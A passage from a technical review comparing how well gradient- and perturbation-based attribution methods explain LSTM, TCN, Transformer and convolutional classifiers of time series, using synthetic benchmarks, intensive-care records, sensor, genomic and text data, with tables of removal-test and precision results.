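They trained LSTMs, TCNs, Transformers, and LSTMs with input-cell attention, which lets the cell attend to inputs from different time steps. The main results cover only networks with an accuracy above 95 percent, so a failure to learn the task cannot explain poor attributions. The ten attribution methods were the six gradient-based ones, ablation, occlusion, permutation, and Shapley sampling.

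### Masking by share of the total score

Ismail and colleagues wanted a removal test without retraining, but agreed with Hooker and colleagues that masked inputs can mislead a network simply because they differ from its training data. They also objected to masking a fixed number of entries, because entries with neighbouring ranks could have very different scores. Scores from every method except ablation fell roughly exponentially with rank.

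Their test therefore removes a share $d$ of the total score. With $R_{(r)}$ for the score at rank $r$, they mask the top $k$ entries, choosing $k$ so that

$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{k}R_{(r)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{2500}R_{(r)}}\approx d$$

For each $d$ from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, they refill the masked entries from the original noise distribution, rerun the same network, and record its accuracy.

Each refilled entry looks like ordinary noise, so Ismail and colleagues consider the masked data to have the same distribution as the training data. This is true of single entries but not quite of whole tables, because a half-erased box never occurs in training. The mismatch is still much smaller than if a constant had replaced the entries.

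Masking a fixed share of the total score affects comparisons between methods, because the number of entries masked depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose one method gives all 2,500 entries nearly equal scores, while another gives the entry at rank $r$ a score proportional to $e^{-r/100}$. Removing 10 percent of the total score masks about 250 entries for the first method and about 11 for the second. Even if both methods put the entries in the same order, accuracy will fall sooner for the first. The random ranking has the same problem because it shuffles the scores of one randomly chosen method, so the number of entries masked depends on which method was chosen.

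Accuracy is only one of the measures. Ismail and colleagues also compute precision, the share of the masked score that lies on informative features, and a recall weighted in the same way:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{top, informative}}R_i}{\sum_{i\in\text{informative}}R_i}$$

Recall is high if the top group contains most of the score assigned to the informative features. Precision and recall change with the masking level, and the area under each metric's curve summarizes that metric in one number.

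### What differs between networks

Ismail and colleagues found that no attribution method did consistently well on all networks. Each network had its own pattern of results, which was similar across datasets. On the LSTM, the methods' accuracy curves were not clearly distinct from the random curve. On the TCN, saliency and SmoothGrad produced the steepest drops in accuracy. Precision and recall also depended most on the choice of network and hardly differed between methods.

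The scores of newer explanation methods also depend on the network. *ShapeX* (2025) reports that competing methods' scores changed significantly when the classifier was an LSTM, a convolutional network or MultiRocket, which uses a large set of fixed convolutions. *CoLaX* (2026) uses synthetic data and areas under precision and recall curves, but tests only Transformer classifiers.

In most cases, the methods with the steepest accuracy curves had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep drop in accuracy did not mean that a method had found the informative features. The masking rule may partly explain this. Of the six gradient-based methods, only saliency and SmoothGrad do not multiply the gradient by the entry's distance from a reference input. That multiplication probably makes scores more uneven. If so, the test masks more entries for saliency and SmoothGrad at every level, and accuracy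 falls sooner whether or not the ranking is good.

Ismail and colleagues also evaluated the methods separately on time steps and variables. They counted a time step as informative if any variable carried the signal in it, and a variable as informative if it carried the signal at any step. The methods identified informative time steps better than informative variables. Within an informative time step, the methods tended to give nearly every variable a high score, so recall over variables was very high and precision very low.

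### The TCN against chance

The main text gives the TCN's areas on two of the designs. The accuracy column shows the average accuracy, in percent, over the masking levels, and a lower value means a steeper drop.

| | Middle box: precision | Middle box: recall | Middle box: accuracy | Moving box: precision | Moving box: recall | Moving box: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.328 | 0.457 | 64.90 | 0.229 | 0.394 | 95.35 |
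| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 64.00 | 0.247 | 0.395 | 92.90 |
| DeepLIFT-SHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 0.435 | 94.05 |

The table has no row for the random ranking, so its precision values can't be read as better than chance. If both designs use the large box, 36 percent of the entries are informative, and a random ranking has an expected precision of 0.36 at every masking level. All six precision values are lower than that. However, they are areas under the precision curve, so they also depend on the range of masking levels covered. If the range is only 10 to 90 percent, chance corresponds to $0.8\times0.36=0.288$. The middle-box values would then be slightly above chance, and the moving-box values at or below it.

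The accuracy values on the moving box are not very informative either. If a network kept 100 percent accuracy until the last masking level and then fell to 50 percent, its average would be 97.5 percent. The averages for the three methods are close to that, so masking their top entries barely lowered the TCN's accuracy. Saliency has the shallowest curve of the three on this design, which contradicts the general statement that saliency and SmoothGrad are steepest on the TCN.

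In the 2021 follow-up, Ismail and colleagues added the missing comparison with a random ranking. They trained the four networks again, repeated each experiment five times, and subtracted the random ranking's area under the precision curve from each method's area. The table gives the average difference over the ten designs for networks with ordinary training. A positive value means the method did better than random.

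| | Saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | GradientSHAP | DeepLIFT-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.110 | −0.083 | −0.097 | −0.088 | −0.098 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.188 | 0.202 | 0.198 | 0.214 |
| TCN | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.233 | 0.248 | 0.235 | 0.263 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | −0.018 | 0.061 | −0.040 | 0.069 | −0.014 |

All six methods outperform the random ranking on the TCN but underperform it on the LSTM. On the Transformer, only integrated gradients and GradientSHAP outperform it. Saliency and SmoothGrad are again the weakest methods on the TCN, consistent with the earlier finding that their steep accuracy curves coincided with low precision. For recall, the methods exceed the random ranking by 0.046 to 0.202 on the TCN but stay close to it on the LSTM, with differences between −0.017 and 0.062.

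The LSTM's lowest differences indicate performance worse than random assignment, though Ismail and colleagues describe negative values as similar to it. These differences are −0.283 on the fixed middle box, −0.072 on the fixed small box and −0.076 on the fixed rare-time design. Each is almost exactly −0.8 times the share of informative entries (0.36, 0.09 and 0.096), as expected if the area covers masking levels from 10 to 90 percent and the LSTM's precision is close to zero. On the middle box, a random ranking would place 36 percent of the masked score on informative features, and the worst method on the LSTM places almost none there.

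If the same range applies to every design, the differences can be converted into average precisions. Random ranking averages 16 percent over the ten designs. The TCN's average ranges from 27 percent with SmoothGrad to 49 percent with DeepLIFT-SHAP, and the LSTM's from 2 percent with saliency to 6 percent with integrated gradients.

### Where the signal is and what the network used

Precision measures whether the top-ranked entries contain the signal. A ranking is faithful if its top entries are the ones the network used, and on these data those can differ widely from the entries that contain the signal. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network may not need all the informative features, so they combine precision and recall with masking.

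A network can classify the series accurately from very few informative entries. In Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sum of nine informative entries averages +9 or −9, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 3, so it has the wrong sign about once in 740 examples. A network could therefore ignore 891 of the 900 informative entries in the large box and still be right 99.9 percent of the time. A faithful attribution method would then have low recall if every informative entry counted equally. The weighted recall partly avoids this problem because unused entries with a score of zero have no weight in it.

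A network can also use entries that contain no signal. The sum of all 2,500 entries has a standard deviation of 50, while the large box shifts it by 900 and the small box by 225, so a network that added up the whole table would hardly ever make a mistake. Its output would respond equally to every entry. Saliency would correctly give them all the same score, but its precision on the benchmark would be no better than chance. Adding up the table works for any design in which the direction of the shift determines the class, as long as the noise is independent from step to step, but it does not work for the positional designs.

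This weakens the case against a method whose precision is near chance, but it doesn't account for the LSTM's results. In the 2021 experiments, the LSTM classified 99 or 100 percent of test examples correctly on every design, which it could not have done from noise alone. Rankings that give almost all of the score to uninformative entries therefore miss something the predictions depended on.

### The reviewers' objection

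NeurIPS accepted the benchmark and published its reviews. One of the four reviewers objected that six of the seven datasets in the submission were really images with one axis called time. The reviewer asked why Ismail and colleagues had not used processes that unfold in time, such as state-space models or Gaussian processes, and suspected that the finding about time steps and variables came from how they had built the data. Another reviewer doubted that the datasets covered most of the problems of real data.

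Ismail and colleagues responded with a new dataset in which the informative features follow a nonlinear autoregressive process and the class depends on the sign of their sum. They reported the same findings on it. The published benchmark generates every design with all seven noise processes. The critical reviewer acknowledged the effort and raised the score from 3 to 4.

The noise now depends on its past values, which answers about half of the objection, but the signal in the box designs is still a constant added to a rectangle. Nothing depends on a trend, a delay, or the order of events. With independent Gaussian noise and a fixed box, shuffling the time steps in the same way in every example would remove no information about the class. The variables are also independent, so the data lack the correlations that would let one variable substitute for another.

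The published paper includes real brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, from which the network has to recognize the task a person was performing. Ismail and colleagues used them to show that scores fall off with rank as they do on synthetic data. However, the informative entries in a brain scan are unknown, so this result doesn't show whether the rankings are right.

The area chair, who argued for accepting the paper by Ismail and colleagues, called the reliance on image-like data "somewhat limiting" and found the relevance of the new dataset unclear, but saw some appeal in the benchmark as a "unit test". That description seems fair, because missing a plain rectangle is good reason to distrust a method, even though a method that finds it may still fail on hospital records.

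### Why the LSTM and the TCN might change places

In intensive care, Meng and colleagues found that gradient-based methods beat the random ranking on the LSTM and came close to it on the TCN. The two studies used the same six gradient-based methods, but almost everything else differs:

| | Synthetic data | Intensive-care records |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps and variables | 50 × 50 | 24 × 164 |
| Training examples | 1,000 | About 25,800 |
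| Relations between variables | None | Many; 42 variables keep the same value at every hour |
| Amount masked | A share of the total score | A share of the entries |
| Replacement | New noise | Mean of the training set |
| Network after masking | The original one | A retrained one |
| Measure of success | Accuracy, precision, recall | AUPRC, AUROC |

The masking method can itself change a removal curve. In 2021 Ismail and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits, where the black background is a natural uninformative value. They masked the same top-ranked pixels with black, with the mean pixel value, and with the mean followed by retraining. Neither curve for the mean matched the curve for black. But Meng and colleagues masked and retrained all their networks in the same way, so the masking method can explain the reversal only if it affects the TCN more than the LSTM.

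For the LSTM, the position of the signal is a more likely reason. Its gradient tends to fade toward earlier time steps, as an earlier study by the same group found, so the last steps get the highest scores. When the box is fixed in the middle, those steps contain only noise. A moving box can come closer to the end, which should improve precision a little. Consistent with this, the 2021 results show a smaller gap to the random ranking with a moving box than with a fixed one, for both saliency and integrated gradients in all four pairs of designs. With integrated gradients on the rare-time designs, for example, the gap shrinks from −0.075 to −0.042.

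A bias toward late entries does much less harm in an intensive-care record. The last hours describe the patient's most recent condition, and they also contain all 42 constant variables, such as age and chronic illnesses. The record is also shorter than the synthetic series, so the gradient for the first hour passes through 23 updates instead of 49. The same bias could therefore ruin the LSTM's ranking on the synthetic data but leave it better than random on the hospital data.

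On the TCN, the attribution methods may beat the random ranking mostly by finding the right time steps. A method that found those steps perfectly but chose among the variables at random would have a precision of 60 percent on the large boxes, where 30 of the 50 variables are informative, 80 percent on the rare-time designs and 12 percent on the rare-feature designs. Its average over all ten designs would be 44 percent, against 16 percent for chance. On the TCN, saliency and SmoothGrad have estimated precisions of 29 and 27 percent, well below that average, and the other four methods have 45 to 49 percent, only slightly above it.

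Identifying the right time steps helps far less on the intensive-care data, because neighbouring hours often hold identical values and the constant variables make the hours even more alike. A ranking has to pick out the right variables, which the methods did badly on the synthetic data. This would explain why the TCN's rankings beat chance on the synthetic data but barely do so on the intensive-care data. The explanation holds only if gradients separate variables better on the other three intensive-care networks than on the TCN. Meng and colleagues did not run separate removal tests for hours and variables, so it remains a guess.

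## Clinical, sensor, genomic and text models: which network fails changes with the study

Other studies have tested attribution methods on more networks and kinds of data. They mostly report failures on networks other than the TCN, such as DeepLIFT failing on networks that use attention, or the plain gradient failing on a residual convolutional network. Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. In one study, the order of two networks reverses depending on the measure used.

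### Three clinical tasks and three networks

The study closest to the intensive-care comparison, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also uses MIMIC-IV. Its models use diagnosis codes, laboratory results and the time between them to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Three networks were trained for each task: StageNet, a recurrent network that tracks the stage of an illness; StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet; and a Transformer. None of the nine combinations of network and task includes a TCN.

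Besides integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, Fan and colleagues tested four methods not yet described here. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on perturbed copies of the input and uses its coefficients as scores. Kernel SHAP does the same, weighting the copies so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. GIM is a gradient-based method for language models that changes how the gradient passes through attention. The fourth method, which they call Chefer after its first author, weights the attention maps by their gradients. It needs attention layers, so it applies to only six of the nine pairs.

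Their score combines two measurements on the trained network, without retraining. Comprehensiveness $C$ is the drop in the predicted probability after removing the features that a method ranks as relevant. Sufficiency $S$ is the drop after removing the features it ranks as irrelevant, which should be small. The score is

$$C\times(1-S)$$

A ranking with $C=0.4$ and $S=0.1$ scores 0.36. If a random ranking loses 0.2 either way, it scores 0.16. Fan and colleagues then counted the pairs in which each method scored higher than another:

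| | Beat the random ranking | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer) | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP pass this test clearly. If the pairs were independent, a method no better than chance would win all nine only once in 512 attempts. DeepLIFT and LIME are harder to judge, because such a method would win six or more pairs about 25 percent of the time. The counts also leave out the size of each win.

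Some of the pairs provide little evidence about attribution. On length of stay, the Transformer was 24 percent accurate, compared with 59 percent for StageNet and 58 percent for StageAttn. Fan and colleagues blame this poor training for the one pair in which gradient-weighted attention did badly. On ketoacidosis, accuracy exceeded 99.5 percent only because the condition is rare, and the AUPRC was between 0.08 and 0.11. Removing data from the record of a patient at almost no risk probably changes the output very little, so the results for those three pairs may depend on tiny differences.

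### Why attention might mislead DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT did worse than the random ranking three times, each time on a network with attention. Fan and colleagues suspect that DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer rules conflict with self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when one part changes. In attention, the softmax does this because the weights must add up to 1, so weight taken from one time step goes to the others.

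Suppose an attention layer outputs $h=\sum_t A_t v_t$, where the weight $A_t$ comes from a softmax over scores $g_t$. The derivative with respect to one score is

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial g_t}=A_t\,(v_t-h)$$

The derivative of the output with respect to the attention score at step $t$ is close to zero whenever the value at that step is close to the output, however much weight the step has. Suppose three steps have values 1, 1 and 0 and scores 3, 3 and 0. The first two steps get a weight of 0.488 each, and the output is 0.976. The derivative for the first score is only 0.012, although that step supplies half of the output. If we exclude the first step from the attention, the second takes over most of its weight and the output falls only to 0.953. If we exclude both, the output falls to 0.

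As in the saturating function on which saliency and ablation failed, each of the two inputs in this example makes the other unnecessary. But in attention, the gradient also flows through the values. The derivative of $h$ with respect to $v_1$ is the full weight, 0.488, so even the plain gradient does not miss the first step entirely.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, a ratio of two differences, is simple for a nonlinearity with one input, but it is also harder to apply to attention. Each softmax weight depends on all the scores and multiplies a value that has changed too, so a layer-by-layer rule needs a convention for dividing these joint changes among the inputs. Fan and colleagues note that the chain rule does not hold for such finite differences, so DeepLIFT can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function.

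Fan and colleagues did not test their explanation, and several of their own results count against self-repair as the main cause. They say self-repair also affects integrated gradients, yet integrated gradients beat the random ranking on all six pairs with attention. GIM, which corrects for self-repair, beat DeepLIFT in only five of nine direct comparisons and ranked first only on a network without attention. They suggest that GIM may need much larger Transformers to show its benefits. The fact that all three defeats involved attention is also weak evidence for self-repair, because six of the nine pairs involve attention. Three defeats placed at random would all fall among those six about 24 percent of the time.

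Better evidence that parts of a Transformer compensate for each other comes from *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026). Ye trained small Transformers to sort sequences of numbers, then switched off components that had large gradients but seemed to matter little. Switching them off one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while switching them off together reduced it by 43.8. These gradients are with respect to the network's weights, not its inputs, so the result does not show that input attributions fail in the same way. Such findings can also be unstable, as the rank correlation between gradient size and the effect of removal ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 over ten training runs on the same task.

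### Convolutional, recurrent and Transformer classifiers under one test

*Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022) compared a convolutional network (CNN), a Transformer and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the series in both directions, on three datasets. FordA consists of a single sensor signal. The ECG dataset contains twelve-lead heart recordings, from which the networks had to recognize a conduction disorder. In the third dataset, which is synthetic, two channels contain a short stretch of higher-frequency sine waves, and the class depends on the sum of the two frequencies.

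The synthetic data was designed in response to the benchmark by Ismail and colleagues, so that a network has to learn how values change over time instead of detecting a constant shift.

Their removal test doesn't require retraining. During the original training, they replaced random blocks of each series, up to 80 percent of it in total, with normally distributed noise. The test masked the top-ranked points with the same kind of noise, so the network had already been trained on inputs with such gaps. They measured the relative drop in the probability of the original class and took the area under its curve. A higher area means a better ranking, unlike in the intensive-care study.

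| | Random | DeepLIFT | DeepLIFT-SHAP | GradientSHAP | Integrated gradients | Shapley sampling | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, synthetic | 0.302 | 0.381 | 0.439 | 0.392 | 0.480 | 0.554 | 0.291 |
| Bi-LSTM, FordA | 0.181 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.283 | 0.364 | 0.380 | 0.207 |
| Bi-LSTM, ECG | 0.088 | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.262 | 0.326 | 0.348 | 0.099 |
| CNN, synthetic | 0.312 | 0.626 | 0.717 | 0.673 | 0.659 | 0.757 | 0.335 |
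| CNN, FordA | 0.214 | 0.483 | 0.487 | 0.419 | 0.485 | 0.499 | 0.247 |
| CNN, ECG | 0.047 | 0.280 | 0.465 | 0.357 | 0.313 | 0.341 | 0.025 |
| Transformer, synthetic | 0.407 | 0.652 | 0.800 | 0.943 | 0.929 | 0.943 | 0.362 |
| Transformer, FordA | 0.248 | 0.309 | 0.330 | 0.382 | 0.438 | 0.650 | 0.272 |
| Transformer, ECG | 0.156 | 0.441 | 0.539 | 0.584 | 0.581 | 0.619 | 0.150 |

The four gradient-based methods beat the random ranking in all 36 combinations. Their average gap over random is 0.31 on both the CNN and the Transformer, but 0.13 on the bi-LSTM. Shapley sampling, the best method overall, also has its smallest gap on the bi-LSTM, so part of the difference may be unrelated to gradients. But the gradient-based methods reach 90 percent of Shapley sampling's gap on the CNN, 66 percent on the Transformer and 53 percent on the bi-LSTM. In this study, the CNN is therefore the easiest of the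 three networks to explain with gradients and the bi-LSTM is the hardest.

The results for perturbation-based methods also differ from those in the other clinical studies. Kernel SHAP falls below the random ranking in four of nine cases here, but it won all nine in Fan and colleagues' study. Shapley sampling ranks near the top here, while Meng and colleagues found it close to random on every sequence network.

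DeepLIFT beats the random ranking on all three datasets with the Transformer, despite its supposed trouble with attention. However, its gap over the random ranking is only 32 to 67 percent of that of integrated gradients on the Transformer, compared with 88 to 99 percent on the CNN. On the bi-LSTM, which has no attention, the figure is also low, at 32 to 44 percent. LSTMs and attention layers both multiply signals that depend on the input, LSTMs through gates and attention layers through attention weights. DeepLIFT may therefore handle this multiplication badly, with or without a softmax.

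### When the same framework gives a different answer

Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*, could not reproduce these results. They left out the special training with noise, which they considered a drawback because it rules out pre-trained networks. Without it, masking the synthetic data with noise led all of their classifiers to predict the same class for every example, and the attribution methods received almost identical scores.

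They responded by masking with several kinds of replacement value, such as zeros and means, and averaging the results. They discarded any replacement for which the methods did not beat the random ranking by at least 15 percent. This rule favours the attribution methods because it removes conditions in which they fail to beat chance, so the remaining gaps between the methods and the random ranking are probably somewhat too large.

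The table shows their areas for two networks, and higher values are again better. ConvTran is a Transformer for time series. ResNet is a convolutional network with skip connections like the TCN's, but without its causal design. The jump data have three channels from motion sensors on people doing a jumping exercise. The press data track eight body positions of people lifting a weight.

| | ConvTran, synthetic | ConvTran, jump | ConvTran, press | ResNet, synthetic | ResNet, jump | ResNet, press |
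|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.433 | 0.500 | 0.402 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.440 |
| Saliency | 0.439 | 0.554 | 0.433 | 0.341 | 0.261 | 0.441 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.460 | 0.683 | 0.699 | 0.586 | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.460 | 0.667 | 0.671 | 0.571 | 0.565 | 0.562 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.435 | 0.679 | 0.691 | 0.429 | 0.575 | 0.529 |
| DeepLIFT-SHAP | 0.449 | 0.660 | 0.672 | 0.515 | 0.572 | 0.540 |

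On ResNet, plain saliency does no better than random on the press data and clearly worse than random on the jump data, while the other four methods do well on both. Someone who tested only saliency would conclude that gradients fail on this convolutional network. On the TCN for intensive care data, however, saliency and SmoothGrad were the two best gradient-based methods by AUPRC.

Two details of the set-up may explain saliency's poor result. The test removes only points with positive scores. For a signed method such as integrated gradients, these are the points that supported the prediction. Saliency in absolute value also gives positive scores to points that opposed the prediction, and removing those can raise the predicted probability. Serramazza and colleagues also padded the shorter jumps with zeros. The gradient can be large at a padded point, so saliency can rank it highly even though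 masking it with zeros changes nothing. Integrated gradients gives padded points a score of zero if the reference input is zero.

On ConvTran, DeepLIFT's gap is at least 90 percent of integrated gradients' gap on every dataset, which makes a general conflict between DeepLIFT and attention even less likely.

The informative features in the synthetic data are known, so Serramazza and colleagues could also measure average precision, which is 0.052 for a random ranking. Integrated gradients scores 0.270 on ConvTran and 0.153 on ResNet. For the same data, networks and attribution method, the removal test reverses this order, with a gap of 0.265 on ResNet and 0.027 on ConvTran.

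An even clearer example is dCAM, which maps the activity of a convolutional network's last layers back to the input. On a modified ResNet, its average precision in finding the planted signal is 0.396, the highest of any method scored on single points, but its removal area is 0.393, almost the same as the random ranking's 0.391. This may be because the network relied on only part of the signal or reacted oddly to the masks.

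Results from Serramazza and colleagues may help explain why Shapley sampling did poorly in intensive care. Each of their synthetic examples has 4,000 points, close to the 3,936 entries of an intensive-care record. When Shapley sampling scored every point separately, its average precision was 0.175 on ResNet and 0.194 on ConvTran. Grouping neighbouring points into chunks and giving each chunk one score raised it to 0.544 and 0.457, and cut the computing time on ConvTran from 6.3 hours to about 7 minutes. With thousands of features, a few random orderings of the features are probably too few to estimate each one's contribution.

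Finally, they question the ECG dataset, which Turbé and colleagues had also used. A simple linear classifier that ignores the order of the time points reached 94.9 percent accuracy on it, compared with 95.5 percent for ResNet and 96.7 percent for ConvTran. Good attributions on such data are therefore weak evidence of how well a method handles patterns in time.

### TCNs on sensor data

Only a few of these studies include a TCN. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) trained TCNs and fully convolutional networks on six datasets, including FordA, pedestrian counts and the electricity use of household devices. They rated nine attribution methods on several properties, including faithfulness. In the main faithfulness test, they replaced up to 20 percent of the input with mean values, starting with the highest-ranked features, and recorded how far the predicted probability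 fell without retraining the networks.

The two architectures scored similarly, and the choice of dataset affected the scores far more. The hardest dataset to explain was NATOPS, in which several variables together describe a gesture. Löffler and colleagues suggest that its features may span more than one variable, so that masking misses part of them.

This does not show that attribution works on the TCN, because the random control also scored well. On FordB, another single-sensor dataset, a random map for the TCN received a faithfulness score of 0.57. The paper describes this score as relatively high and as a sign that the other methods' scores were not entirely reliable. Masking without retraining may have disrupted the network's predictions, in which case the similar scores for the two architectures are weak evidence that the methods work equally well on both.

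Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t get me wrong*, the journal version of the work, again found that no method was consistently best.

Attribution methods did worse on recurrent networks. In preliminary trials, Löffler and colleagues saw noisy or vanishing attribution scores on LSTMs and left these networks out of the classification experiments. They did train a bidirectional LSTM to label every time step in recordings from an electric screwdriver, but no attribution method worked reliably on it. The LSTM was still accurate, at 85 percent against 83 percent for the convolutional network U-Time, on which some methods did work.

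They also found that faithfulness depends on how a network is trained. In fully convolutional networks of identical design, dropout (switching off random units during training) gave better scores in the main test than penalties on large weights. The networks' accuracies on FordA differed by less than 1 percentage point. When the test masked one connected stretch instead of the highest-ranked points, penalties on the squared weights gave better scores on FordA and FordB. A comparison of one trained TCN with one trained LSTM can therefore reflect differences in training as well as in architecture.

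*What about the Latent Space?* (2023) compares LSTMs, CNNs and a TCN on ten simulated tasks and on vibration data from machine bearings. It describes the CNN and the TCN as more reliable than the LSTM, but this refers to how well they classify. On tasks where the class depended on the phase of a wave, the TCN was right 98.4 percent of the time and the LSTM 51.6 percent, hardly better than guessing, so no attribution method could have found useful features in that LSTM. When the class depended on the presence of a short pattern, the LSTM did best, with 85.4 percent against 74.4 for the TCN and 62.2 for the CNN. The paper also warns that gradient-based scores can vanish in recurrent networks, and recommends an LSTM with input-cell attention as consistently reliable.

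Its main finding, which applies to all the networks, is that attribution maps are hard to interpret when the class depends on frequency, phase or amplitude, because no particular time step carries the signal. A sine wave, for example, has the same frequency throughout, so a scattered map on such data may be faithful.

Even with a single convolutional design, the attribution methods rank differently from dataset to dataset. In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) started from an empty series and restored points in order of importance until the network matched its original predictions in 90 percent of cases. A good ranking of the points should reach that level with few of them.

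| Share of points needed | Saliency | Integrated gradients | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 32% | 11% | 6% |
| Face detection from brain signals | 48% | 63% | 25% |
| FordA | 88% | 70% | 44% |
| Hand gestures | 20% | 12% | 26% |

Saliency needs more points than integrated gradients on three of these four datasets, but fewer on the face data, which have 144 channels. Ablation is best on three of the datasets and worst on the gesture data. Mercier and colleagues give no figures for a random ranking here, so it is unclear whether needing 88 percent of the points on FordA is better than chance. They explained only 100 examples per dataset, which makes small differences unreliable.

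### Genomic data and text

The plain gradient, or saliency, performed best in a study of human genomes. In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) predicted body height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 people. The input had no time axis, and the networks were feed-forward with three hidden layers and no convolutions or recurrence. Reynolds and Pan tested saliency, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad's noise averaging.

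To measure recall, they added 400 artificial variants with known links to height and counted how many ranked in the top 1 percent. To measure precision, they trained a second network on the real variants plus an equal number of decoys, which resembled real variants but had no connection to height. The decoys serve as a control because a random ranking would fill half its top places with them.

Noise averaging raised recall by about 0.16 on average and precision by about 0.06. Recall cannot be negative, so average recall with noise averaging must be at least about 0.16. A random ranking would place only 1 percent of the artificial variants in the top 1 percent, for a recall of 0.01, about one-sixteenth of that minimum. Gradients therefore work on these networks. Saliency had the best overall score for recall, precision and stability.

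However, ranking variants is easier than explaining one prediction. Reynolds and Pan averaged each variant's absolute scores over about 33,000 people before ranking them, which removes much of the noise that can spoil a single map. Even so, across ten networks that differed only in the random order of the training data, the typical variant's average score had a standard deviation of 40 to 50 percent of its mean.

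Research on text had produced conflicting results for different networks before most of these studies appeared. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared a CNN, an LSTM and a Transformer and found gradient-based methods best across tasks and architectures. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, found that the quality of the rankings, compared with masking random words, depended on both the network and the dataset. They masked words in steps and retrained after each step, as in ROAR, but also computed new scores from each retrained network before masking more, so that the ranking could include words that became important only after others had been masked.

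In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) planted artificial clues in the training texts, so that they knew which words an LSTM or a Transformer had learned to rely on. Some popular versions of the attribution methods missed even simple clues. The researchers recommend repeating this check for every new combination of task and network.

### Where the studies agree and differ

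Gradient-based methods most often did poorly on recurrent networks. They had their smallest gaps on the bi-LSTM of Turbé and colleagues, fell below chance on the LSTM in the synthetic data of Ismail and colleagues, and did not work reliably on the bi-LSTM of Löffler and colleagues. The exception is the LSTM in the intensive care study, where all six methods beat the random ranking. The methods mostly did well on convolutional networks, apart from the TCN in the intensive care study and plain saliency on ResNet.

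This does not show that the TCN result was an accident, because no other study tested a TCN on a comparable dataset. Meng and colleagues had 164 variables, many of them correlated. Among the sensor datasets, FordA has one variable, and those tested by Turbé and colleagues and by Serramazza and colleagues have at most twelve. If gradients on a TCN find the right time steps but mix up the variables, datasets with so few variables would hardly reveal it. The architectures also differ. The TCN used by Löffler and colleagues pools its features over all time steps before it predicts, and the CNN and ResNet are not TCNs.

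The table lists the comparisons with a random control. The genomic entry rests on the chance level calculated above.

| Study | Network | Test | Did gradient-based methods beat random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | LSTM, Transformer, IMV-LSTM | ROAR | Yes, all six |
| Meng and colleagues | TCN | ROAR | Barely, and within the likely noise |
| Ismail and colleagues, 2021 | TCN, LSTM with input-cell attention | Precision on known features | Yes, all six |
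| Ismail and colleagues, 2021 | LSTM | Precision on known features | No, all six were worse |
| Ismail and colleagues, 2021 | Transformer | Precision on known features | Only integrated gradients and GradientSHAP |
| Fan and colleagues | StageNet | Probability drop, no retraining | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on all 3 tasks |
| Fan and colleagues | StageAttn, Transformer | Probability drop, no retraining | Integrated gradients in 6 of 6 pairs, DeepLIFT in 3 of 6 |
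| Turbé and colleagues | CNN, Transformer | Probability drop after training with noise | Yes, all four |
| Turbé and colleagues | Bi-LSTM | Probability drop after training with noise | Yes, all four, by smaller margins |
| Serramazza and colleagues | ConvTran | Probability drop, several masks | Yes, all five, but only just on synthetic data |
| Serramazza and colleagues | ResNet | Probability drop, several masks | Yes, except saliency on the two real datasets |
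| Löffler and colleagues | TCN | Probability drop, no retraining | Unclear, since a random map also scored well |
| Reynolds and Pan | Feed-forward network | Recall of planted variants | Yes, on average, with noise averaging |

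## LSTMs: gradients that fade toward earlier time steps

In the studies described so far, gradient-based methods performed worst on recurrent networks. A common explanation is that an LSTM's gradient shrinks as it moves back through time, so early entries get scores near zero whether or not they mattered. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) derived this effect for saliency in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* and tested it on artificial data and brain scans. Only part of their evidence supports it, because the plain LSTM never learned the task on most of the artificial datasets.

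### One factor per time step

If the network predicts from the hidden state at the last step $T$, the chain rule gives the gradient for the input at step $t$ as

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_T}\,D_T\,D_{T-1}\cdots D_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t},\qquad D_i=\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

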